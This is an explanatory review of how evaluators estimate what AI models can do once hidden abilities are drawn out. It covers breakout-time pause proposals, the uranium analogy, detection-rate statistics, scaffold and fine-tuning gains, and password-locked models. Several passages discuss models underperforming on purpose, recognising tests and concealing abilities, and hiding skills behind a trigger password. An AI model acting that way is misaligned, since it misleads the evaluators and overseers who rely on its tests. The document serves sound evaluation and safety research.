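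*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should do their elicitation testing before release if they will have no control afterwards, and should keep monitoring if they retain control. In both cases, it recommends publishing the measured capability as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions, so that users know what the developer did and did not try.

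### A pause defined by breakout time

Some researchers had already applied the term to countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open questions about how governments could lengthen AI breakout times, for example by dismantling data centres or chip factories. It warns that if AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a country with little computing power. Governments might then have to delete their strongest systems and return to weaker ones, and it looks difficult to verify that a rival had done so.

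Most proposals for a pause set a fixed level of capability or amount of computing power, but one published online in September 2026, shortly before an expected summit between the American and Chinese presidents, would set a minimum breakout time. Governments would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one, and would limit permitted models so that this took at least two to three years. A model counts as gravely dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons.

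The author wants to be confident of at least one year to react, and chose a breakout time of two to three years because the estimates are so uncertain. A three-year estimate could be wrong by a factor of three and still leave one year, but the same error in a one-year estimate would leave only four months, which is too short. The limit would also change with circumstances. For example, if somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could order the deletion of the strongest permitted model. The authority could also loosen one restriction and tighten another, since a weaker permitted model with more chips might give the same breakout time as a stronger model with fewer.

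Uranium enrichment gets faster as it nears weapons grade. Iran's remaining step from 60% to 90%, for example, would have taken only about 1% of the work it had already done. One proposed difference between uranium and AI is that each pound of enriched uranium takes the same amount of work, whereas AI progress speeds up as it goes. This is true of quantity, since a plant that has made one bomb's worth of 90% uranium from natural uranium needs just as much work to make the next. But the level of enrichment is a closer parallel to a capability threshold than the quantity is.

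Correcting the premise helps the proposal. Its main advice is to stop well short of the danger because the last stretch is quick, which is also why the 2015 Iran deal capped enrichment at 3.67%. But the negotiators could calculate how long that stretch would take, and nobody has a comparable formula for AI.

The target would also be hard to meet on the author's own estimates. The author expects fully self-improving AI in one to two years at the current pace, and puts the best open-weight models six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Deleting the closed models would therefore add at most six to eight months, since anyone could start again from the open ones. The total would be roughly 18 to 32 months, and a team that already knew which methods worked might need less. Limits on chips would have to provide the remaining delay needed to meet the target.

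### Where the comparison with uranium holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that many of these works don't depend on a close resemblance between the two technologies, in response to critics who often object that they are too different. Some of the works borrow concepts from nuclear strategy to describe AI more precisely, and others use a nuclear policy to explain why something similar would fail for AI. Breakout time can be useful in both ways.

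Breakout time separates ability from intent. Germany could build a nuclear bomb, but few people worry that it will. Similarly, a model may be easy to unlock even if nobody wants to. An evaluator can estimate how much effort unlocking would take without guessing anyone's motives. Estimating the risk also requires estimating how many people would want to try, which breakout time doesn't measure.

Breakout time also depends on the actor. A state with a working centrifuge cascade can turn a stock of 60% uranium into weapons-grade material sooner than a state that has to build one first. Similarly, someone who holds a model's weights can draw out a dangerous capability sooner if they also have a cluster of chips and an experienced engineer.

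The third similarity is that most of the work comes early. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars building a model, while unlocking an ability in it can cost very little by comparison. This is partly true by definition, because an ability counts as latent only if bringing it out is far cheaper than training a new model. If a model lacks the ability, most of the work remains to be done, and a cheap round of fine-tuning will not supply it. An analyst can tell how much work remains from uranium's enrichment level, but evaluators have to try to bring out a model's ability to find out how much work it takes.

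### Where it fails

Model weights are a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing, whereas enriched uranium is a physical stock. If Iran had given another state some of its uranium enriched to 60%, it would have had less left. Hatz reports that one of the main works on controlling AI through its hardware compares chips to uranium but concedes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

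If one skilled group fine-tunes an open-weight model past the threshold and posts the result, everyone else's breakout time falls to the time it takes to download it. An estimate for an unskilled attacker therefore has to include how quickly the fastest group that might share its work could reach the threshold, as well as what the attacker could do alone. For uranium, a state's breakout time depends on its own enrichment equipment unless somebody sells it material.

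The unlocking cost of a released model can also fall without any change to the model itself, whereas uranium enriched to 60% stays at 60% until someone enriches it further. A better scaffold or fine-tuning method, once published, may work on every model already in circulation, so C(T) depends on the date as well as the threshold. It will generally fall as long as techniques remain public and computing gets cheaper. Cryptography is a closer precedent than uranium. Researchers published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, but consumers didn't have computers powerful enough to run it until the early 1990s. By then, the method had long been public, and governments that wanted to restrict strong encryption had to contend with that.

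Evaluators can also contribute to this fall. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. An evaluator who publishes the easiest route in full so that others can check the estimate also shows attackers how to follow it.

The computing power needed to train new models falls in a similar way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calculates that, if algorithms keep improving at the current rate, inspectors would have to cut the minimum size of chip cluster they monitor to a third each year to keep the same check on capabilities. After three years, the minimum would be 27 times smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies hidden computing capacity as the problem most likely to defeat inspectors as this minimum falls,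 because existing detection methods struggle with small facilities.

Another difference is that nobody can list all the ways to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. A state that wants a uranium bomb has to separate isotopes, and physics limits how much of that work it can skip. An attacker with a model may succeed through a clever prompt, a new tool, a different training method or a combination nobody has tried. Sagan doubted that any general measure of nuclear latency could work, even though the main ways to make a bomb were well known, an advantage that evaluators of AI models don't have.

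Finally, a model that writes good code can help an attacker build the scaffold or prepare the training data, whereas a bomb can't help enrich uranium. The starting model therefore affects how fast the work goes as well as how much is left to do. A breakout estimate based on human engineers alone could become too long as soon as a better coding model comes out, even if the dangerous model has not changed.

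### How much certainty is enough

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was politically willing to accept. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

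The one-year target for Iran was a choice of this kind, and so are the two to three years in the September proposal. With better measurement, a government can learn that a model's breakout time is probably about eight months, but it must still decide whether eight months is enough.

Daley adds that people can use real technical uncertainty for political ends. A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a test ban emphasised how well this might work, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be and the consequences of getting caught. An AI agreement would be even more vulnerable to this tactic because nobody can list every route. An opponent can always name one that the evaluators haven't tried, and the evaluators cannot prove that it wouldn't work.

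More monitoring may not settle disputes about compliance. Inspectors who check how a data centre uses its chips may also learn about military projects or trade secrets. If a government fears this, it will restrict their access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Daley suggests that rivals test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, using agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat and publishing the range of uncertainty. Daley hopes this will slow the cycle but does not expect it to end.

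Daley considers a regime that would require states to declare large training runs. Daley defends this as a near-term measure, because such runs are fairly visible, but warns that computing power is not a permanent proxy for capability. Models can gain new abilities from extra computing time when they are used, without a new training run. Computing power is an even worse proxy for latent capabilities, since most fine-tuning is far too small to count as a large run. Detection also needs to come early, because discovering a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", in Daley's words.

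### Replacing the attacker with a stronger one

A failed test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but a regulator usually wants an upper bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer for the point that elicitation can provide an upper bound only under strong assumptions, which Clymer's analysis sets out.

Evaluators can't test the people who will misuse a model, so they substitute a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as they are. If the team fails, the real attackers should fail too. In Clymer's example, a company hires 100 full-time contractors to represent lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are more skilled, and they can read the same published research.

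The argument holds only if the conditions of use stay fixed. Clymer accepts that a developer probably cannot assemble a team that can match the whole machine learning research community, including its future inventions. While the weights are secure, the developer can address this by repeating the tests as techniques improve and tightening access if the scores rise. After an open release, repeating the tests may show that the earlier bound was wrong, but the model will already be public.

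Clymer applies the same idea to a model that might underperform on purpose. The evaluators fine-tune it to produce a version at least as capable on the dangerous task as the original could be in use. For this to work, a model that would hold back on the final test must also hold back on the practice tasks, so that training can correct it. The training must also penalise weak answers, and the penalty must stop the model from holding back.

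Any of these steps can fail. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and randomly put five in the practice set. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the final test, the training doesn't address the problem. Penalties can fail when human examples are worse than what the model could do by itself. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts might have made them worse. And if the training works by rewarding success, evaluators can't reward the model's best strategy if it never tries it. Clymer thinks that people could often deal with this by telling the model which strategy to try, but they would need to know the strategy.

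### The assumptions behind a safety claim

Even a perfect bounding adversary would not be enough, because evaluators must also choose the right tasks. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions a developer makes when treating a model's failure on tests as evidence of safety. Three concern existing models and seven future ones. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend each assumption, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

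| Assumption | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm | Possibly for human misuse; much harder for a model acting alone |
| Nobody can do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy task | Possibly for misuse; unclear for a model acting alone |
| Elicitation was adequate | Possibly for misuse, if evaluators have better access than attackers; unclear for a model acting alone |
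| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered the new kinds of harm | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for a model acting alone |
| The proxy tasks measure the early-warning abilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The early-warning abilities must come before the dangerous ones | Not rigorously at present |
| Elicitation of the early-warning abilities was adequate | Same difficulties as for existing models |
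| The gap between warning and danger is large enough to act in | No |
| Evaluators track everything that increases capability | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Not yet, for lack of a track record |

Evaluators can't ask a model to release a pathogen, so they set a harmless proxy task that seems to need the same skill. Proxies are easy to choose badly, because failing one rules out the dangerous task only if that task can't be done without the skill being tested. For instance, a model that can't plan a laboratory procedure from memory might still be able to help someone by looking the procedure up.

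A safety claim that depends on several uncertain assumptions deserves less confidence than any one of them. If a developer were 90% sure of each of the three assumptions about an existing model, and the possible errors were independent, it could be only 73% sure that all three held. For the seven assumptions about future models, the figure would be 48%. These percentages are only illustrative, and the errors may well be related.

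For misuse, much of the argument depends on whether the evaluators are better than the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart observe in their companion paper that evaluators can get an advantage from privileged access, such as a version of the model without safety training. But this advantage lasts only while attackers lack the same access. If the weights leak, evaluators lose most of it, so a claim about what the model can't do depends on the company's computer security.

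States pose a further problem because their abilities are secret, so an evaluator cannot know what standard a model would have to beat. Barnett and Thiergart think this may matter less while models are no better than human experts, since a capable state could do the work itself. It would matter again if a model made attacks much cheaper or let the state run thousands at once, which even a weaker model could do.

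### What a known detection rate would give

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, approach the problem statistically. They place danger on a single scale and let y_t be a model's true level at time t. Evaluators run tests aimed at different levels, and their estimate ŷ is the highest level at which a test detects danger. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. The probability that the estimate comes out at or below some level y is then

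F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

The estimate falls below y only if every test between y and the true level misses. This is less likely when those tests are more sensitive.

The paper's first example compares two test programmes on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Constant sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger reproduce its results. If models advance by one unit per period, the more sensitive programme detects that they have crossed the threshold after an average of 0.5 periods, and almost never misses it. The less sensitive programme takes an average of about 1.5 periods when it detects the crossing, and has an 8% chance of missing it before models reach the top of the scale.

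Bova and colleagues then let sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, to represent evaluators running out of money for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 9% for the better programme and 41% for the weaker one, even though the tests around the threshold are as good as before. One unit of good testing above the threshold gives little protection if the programme is weak. Putting all the effort into the higher levels, however, gives evaluators little warning as models approach the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend spreading a limited budget between the current frontier and more dangerous levels.

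The paper defines bias as the average estimate minus the true level. This can only be zero or negative, because the paper assumes that tests never report a danger that isn't there, yet the paper calls the bias positive. With constant sensitivity k, the average shortfall approaches 1/k, which is half a unit for the better programme and two units for the weaker one. A missed route causes an error in the same direction.

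Their model can also give an upper bound, though they leave that to future work. With constant sensitivity k, the chance that the estimate is more than g units below the true level is e^(−kg). Adding about 3/k units to the estimate would therefore give an upper bound that holds 95% of the time. The better programme would need to add 1.5 units and the weaker one 6, which is more than half the scale.

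The value of k is hard to find because it has to include the chance of missing abilities that the evaluators don't know how to bring out, and they cannot learn this chance by counting their successes. Bova and colleagues concluded that the sensitivities would be hard to infer for real evaluations. Real tests also produce false alarms, and dangerous abilities can't be neatly ranked on one scale.

Running more tests may not help either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if a harm is rare enough, no realistic number of clean results can certify its absence. This implies that developers should look for evidence other than larger benchmarks. It is not yet known whether adaptive testing, in which evaluators adjust their approach as they learn, could do better. According to the paper, a model that recognises tests would probably make matters worse. If the model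 settles on a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, every result reflects that strategy, so combining many kinds of test adds little information.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion about models that conceal what they can do. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can hide an ability by behaving exactly like a model that lacks it, so a safety claim based on behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperates. Pushing the model harder does not remove this limit, but an evaluator that draws finer distinctions might. If the model misses some of the evaluator's distinctions, exhaustive questioning will reveal that it does. The result shows that perfect concealment is possible in principle, but it does not show that any current model achieves it.

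Evaluators can roughly estimate their detection rate by comparing what their tests found with what a model could actually do. They can retest an old model with newer techniques to see how much the original tests missed, or hide a known ability in a model and ask another team to find it.

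## Measurements of what later techniques added to unchanged models

Researchers retest an old model with prompts, tools, scaffolds or light training developed after the model was finished, and compare the new score with the old one. The difference is an elicitation gap that the later techniques have closed.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, since ten points on a mathematics test may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten points on a quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put gains in a common unit by estimating how much more training compute (computing power) would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, or p* with a new technique. If a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to score p*, the compute-equivalent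 gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much on that test as five times the training compute would have.

In one example from Davidson and colleagues, a model makes 100 attempts at a math word problem, and a second model scores them and submits the best. With this technique, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat a 175-billion-parameter version without it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds like this one, drawn from comparisons that other papers happened to report.

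They sorted the techniques into five classes. The table gives one example of each.

| Class | Example | Gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of training | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several tests | None | 10 |
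| Scaffolding | An agent that tries out programs and learns from its failures | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| Choosing a solution | Marking 100 attempts and submitting the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques applied to models after their initial training. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as training with more than 5 times the compute would have, and some as much as training with more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper puts the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be about $500,000.

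These costs leave out human labour, which can cost more than the compute. One technique trains the marking model on people's judgements of each step in a solution. The fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the pre-training compute, or roughly $500 for a model like GPT-4. But people had to label 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

The gains are also less exact than they look. If extra training barely helps on some test, any technique that does help will seem equivalent to an enormous amount of extra compute. One of the formulas that Davidson and colleagues tried gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics test, and they doubted figures like this. Their estimate for step-by-step reasoning relied on a large model that its developer had trained too little for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was.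 Data from newer models gave a much lower estimate. They could give no figure for many agents, because a model without a scaffold can't attempt the task however much compute goes into training it.

An evaluator also cannot estimate the combined effect of several techniques by multiplying their individual gains. Six techniques used in AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, together raised one model's success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of them slightly lowered the score when the developers added them. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as techniques accumulate, but had too little data to say how fast.

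### METR's elicitation procedure

In March 2024 METR published a procedure for estimating how much moderate further effort would raise a model's score, without the evaluators making all of that effort. The procedure requires one set of tasks for practice and another for the final test.

Evaluators start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model at least until it follows instructions, uses tools and pursues a goal. They also give it a command line, let it reason before it acts, and provide a way to manage tasks too long for it to take in at once. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, they use whichever performs best.

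They then run the practice tasks and sort the failures by cause. Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task, while real ones have no obvious fix, for example when the model misunderstands a technical concept. METR also has a category for tradeoffs, where a fix exists but might hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would fix that failure but could cause failures on other tasks.

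A model that always underestimates how many tokens a plan will need has a bias that a little training could correct. If a model instead guesses too high as often as too low, it probably can't make the estimate, and METR counts the failure as real.

Evaluators keep working on the practice set until they have removed every spurious failure and addressed the other major types. If new causes keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five most important. When a failure involves a tradeoff, they can either correct it during the final test, as they would a spurious failure, or try to fix it beforehand and accept any failures that remain. An outsider can check all this by reading the transcripts, because every failure that counts needs a written explanation.

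Some patterns in the scores suggest a problem with the evaluation. If repeated runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. A much higher score on the practice set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have fitted the agent too closely to the practice tasks. If the total falls after they exclude or repeat some runs, somebody may be gaming the test.

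Finally, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is sufficient. METR recommends checking this afterwards by asking another team to beat the score or by comparing the forecast with what agents later achieved. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the procedure.

### What elicitation added to GPT-4

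METR published a companion measurement on agents built from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, difficult science questions and rough numerical estimates. It kept these tasks separate from the ones it used to develop the agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on a task, by which point scores had levelled off.

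With a simple scaffold, the pre-trained GPT-4 scored 5%. The fine-tuned version that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30% with the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together these changes raised the score to 38%.

OpenAI's fine-tuning therefore raised scores about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's own work added much less, and the gain was not statistically significant. However, each score had a margin of error of six points, so a true gain of about 16 points would also fit the data if the errors were independent. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable after competent fine-tuning to act as an agent, but still expected substantial room for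 improvement.

The measurement could be too high or too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the measured gain from OpenAI's fine-tuning may be too large. METR also left out some families of tasks on which an agent had never succeeded, which could exaggerate the differences between agents. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and someone with the weights might have done better. OpenAI had also probably trained its model more on tasks like these than on dangerous ones, where easy improvements might remain.

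### Llama 3.1 405B and long reasoning

A much larger gain came when developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering. Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published its weights in July 2024, before these methods were widely available.

Early in 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* how little training it might take to improve a model's mathematics. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, had a Google model write out its reasoning for each, and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Fine-tuning a model on these took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students that has only 30 problems. The model solved 8 (26.7%) before fine-tuning and 15 (50.0%) after. It solved 17 (56.7%) when the team also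 stopped it from ending its reasoning too soon.

The short training run was only part of the work. When the team trained the model on 1,000 questions picked at random, it scored only 36.7%. Training it on all 59,000 produced a score of 53.3%, but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. An attacker who wanted to repeat this for a dangerous skill would need a stronger model to write the examples and a way to tell which ones were worth keeping.

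Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has less than a tenth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. Their result therefore did not show that anyone could now turn the larger model into a reasoning model very cheaply, as some commentators concluded.

Better evidence about Llama came in August 2025 from the developer Nous Research. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining Llama 3.1 405B on about 5 million examples, 3.5 million of which included reasoning. Some of that reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released six months after Llama. The retrained model scored 81.9% on the 2024 AIME and 78.1% on the 2025 AIME. The 2025 problems did not exist when Meta trained Llama, so the model could not have memorised them during that training.

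The run took 71,616 chip-hours on Nvidia's newer B200s, or about 16 days on 192 chips. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, this would cost about $290,000, compared with $28 for the 7 chip-hours in the Qwen experiment. The figure leaves out salaries, failed attempts and data preparation, but it is still far less than the cost of building a leading system from scratch. By August 2025, then, competition mathematics was a latent capability of the original Llama. It is unclear whether 1,000 examples would have been enough to elicit it.

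The final score is more certain than the size of the gain. The retrained model scored 11.4% on the 2024 AIME with reasoning switched off, but that isn't the original Llama's score. Retraining may have made the model worse in this mode, since it also scored much lower on a general knowledge test with reasoning off (73.6%) than with it on (87.2%). The result also depends on who does the retraining. Cogito 405B, another reasoning model of the same size, scored only 40.8% on the same competition.

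Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that their model had already learned to reason during pre-training and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents this as a finding of the experiment. The explanation is plausible for fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, as it was for Wang and colleagues' single algebra problem. But five million examples, many written by stronger models, may also have taught Llama new methods. The distinction hardly matters for estimating the risk of an open release, because an attacker can use the stronger models too.

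METR's procedure would probably have underestimated Llama in July 2024. It lists difficulty with mental arithmetic and logic as a real failure, which evaluators should count against the model if they don't manage to fix it themselves. A year later, another team had found a way to fix much of this difficulty.

### How much scaffolds matter for current agents

Scaffolds, which many papers call harnesses, are easier to study than training because researchers can swap them. In 2024 the choice of scaffold made a large difference on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that late that year the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with a minimal one. Published scores for GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey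 of agent design.

The gap later narrowed in AISI's tests, perhaps because models improved or because the benchmark became too easy to separate them. The survey also found a narrower range for Claude Opus (73.2% to 77.6%), but it combined scores from two versions of the model, so the scaffold may not account for all of that difference.

Some comparisons still show larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a related test, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding product. If commercial scaffolds routinely added that much, evaluators who used plain ones would underestimate the models' capabilities.

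METR looked for such an effect in its own measurements and didn't find one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares scaffolds by the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a human expert would need, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and in Triframe, which generates and rates several possible actions before each step.

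METR repeatedly resampled the results to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 32 million tokens in Claude Code instead of 8 million barely changed its result.

The online essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the recent improvement in real work had come from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR had missed it by never testing models in them. METR replied that it had tested both. But METR's agents work alone, whereas most users of these products check and redirect the work. In METR's tests, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Someone misusing a model would often be there to guide it, so these products might help them more than METR's results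 suggest.

Luck also makes scaffolds hard to compare, because an agent that repeats a test will not solve exactly the same tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds, then repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks from one version of SWE-bench, a repeat typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds.

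The exceptions depended on the model. A scaffold called OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. With another model, OpenCode led a simpler scaffold by 14 points on the hardest tasks. An evaluator who chose a scaffold because it worked well with an older model could therefore underestimate a newer model's capabilities.

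Liu and Han also tried Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier. Out of 45 tasks, the number it solved was within one of its usual result, so a year of product development made no visible difference. But with so few tasks, the researchers would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that scaffolds had little effect on success across its 642 tasks. With three models and three scaffolds, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task itself. However, one model lost about six to seven points in one of the scaffolds.

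Coding may be a special case, though. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the gap between scaffolds was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, at 28 points on the harder questions, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5.

The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so its structure may not explain the whole difference. But the scaffold does seem to matter more on some tasks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far scaffolds agree on which models are best, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on a web-browsing test to 0.852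 on a test of reproducing scientific results.

A bad scaffold can hide much of a model's capability. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% when researchers connected it only minimally to the test and 73.4% when they connected it fully. For coding evaluations, a mistake like that is probably a bigger risk than failing to invent a better scaffold.

### The dispute over an untapped overhang

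AI researchers often use "overhang" to mean the capability that existing models have but nobody has yet brought out. They disagree about how large it is.

Some people think that in three years researchers will know how to get far more out of today's models, even if nobody can say how now. They point out that people discovered much of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, and that competing companies tend to build the next model instead of studying the last one. Evaluators may also be biased towards underestimating what later techniques will add, because it is easy to assume that a technique doesn't exist if you can't think of it.

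Sceptics reply that developers now do much of the elicitation themselves, through reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, so there may be little left to elicit on such tasks. When a model fails to fix a difficult bug, the cause often looks like weak understanding, which no scaffold would correct. Sceptics also cite METR's experience with GPT-4, where the evaluators' efforts achieved much less than OpenAI's fine-tuning. They accept that reasoning models revealed a real overhang, and some think more elicitation could make current models considerably more helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

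Much of the disagreement concerns messy work with no clear measure of success, which is hard to reward in training. One proposal is to measure how well a model does on the tasks its developer trained it for, and assume that better elicitation could make it equally good at messy ones. This gives a cautious estimate if both kinds of work draw on the same skills, but the estimate could still be too low if the dangerous task suits the model better than the training tasks do.

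Researchers could test the sceptics' view by applying the latest techniques to the best models from a year ago and checking whether they match today's. Hermes 4 is a partial test. Its base model, Llama 3.1 405B, was ten months older than the version of DeepSeek-R1 that Teknium and colleagues used for comparison. After retraining, Llama came within 5 points of R1 on the 2024 AIME and within about 10 on a coding test. Tests of Llama as originally released would not have revealed most of this ability.

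The scaffold results only partly support the sceptics. They suggest that changing the scaffold adds little to a coding model that its developer has already trained heavily. But the biggest gains for GPT-4 and Llama came from training, and swapping scaffolds doesn't show how much further training would add. The training overhang could therefore still be large, although there is no comparable measurement for the newest models.

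### Unknown techniques and dangerous tasks

Retesting old models can measure only the gains from techniques that already exist. In July 2024, an evaluator could have tried every technique in Davidson and colleagues' survey on Llama 3.1 405B, but could not have trained it on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which did not exist yet. Evaluators today likewise cannot test a new model with techniques that have yet to be invented. Past gains give some idea of how large an unexpected gain can be, but they are a poor guide to when the next will come, since one new training method can matter more than years of small improvements.

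Published gains are also a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to report techniques that worked and to choose tests on which those techniques did well. This makes the typical gain look too large, even though the record leaves out techniques that haven't been invented yet.

Gains on ordinary benchmarks may not carry over to dangerous tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had a compute-equivalent gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. Access to tools greatly improved one model's mathematics but not its translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. Most of the gains in coding and mathematics come from tasks that a computer can mark, so the same techniques might help less with planning laboratory work, where feedback is weaker. They might instead help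 more if the developer has never tried to improve that skill. To find out, evaluators would have to repeat the comparison on a proxy task close to the dangerous one.

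## Controlled experiments on models with a known hidden capability

Retesting an old model shows how much a new elicitation technique adds, but not how much ability is still hidden. To measure that, evaluators need a model whose real ability they already know, so some researchers build one. They take a model that can do a task, hide the ability, and then try to recover it without using what they know about where it is hidden. They call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

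Researchers can suppress, remove or prevent an ability in a model, and the methods differ in how much of the ability they are meant to leave in place. A password lock leaves the ability intact and only stops the model from showing it without the password. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Developers can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the material.

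### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied when fine-tuning brings out an ability that ordinary prompts miss. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model on good solutions to programming problems and poor ones from a much weaker model. They paired the good solutions with prompts that contained the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" and the poor solutions with prompts that had no password or a wrong one. After this training, the model wrote good code when the prompt included the password and poor code otherwise.

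The researchers then tried to recover the good code without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. When the researchers locked several subjects with different passwords, training the model on one subject usually unlocked the others too.

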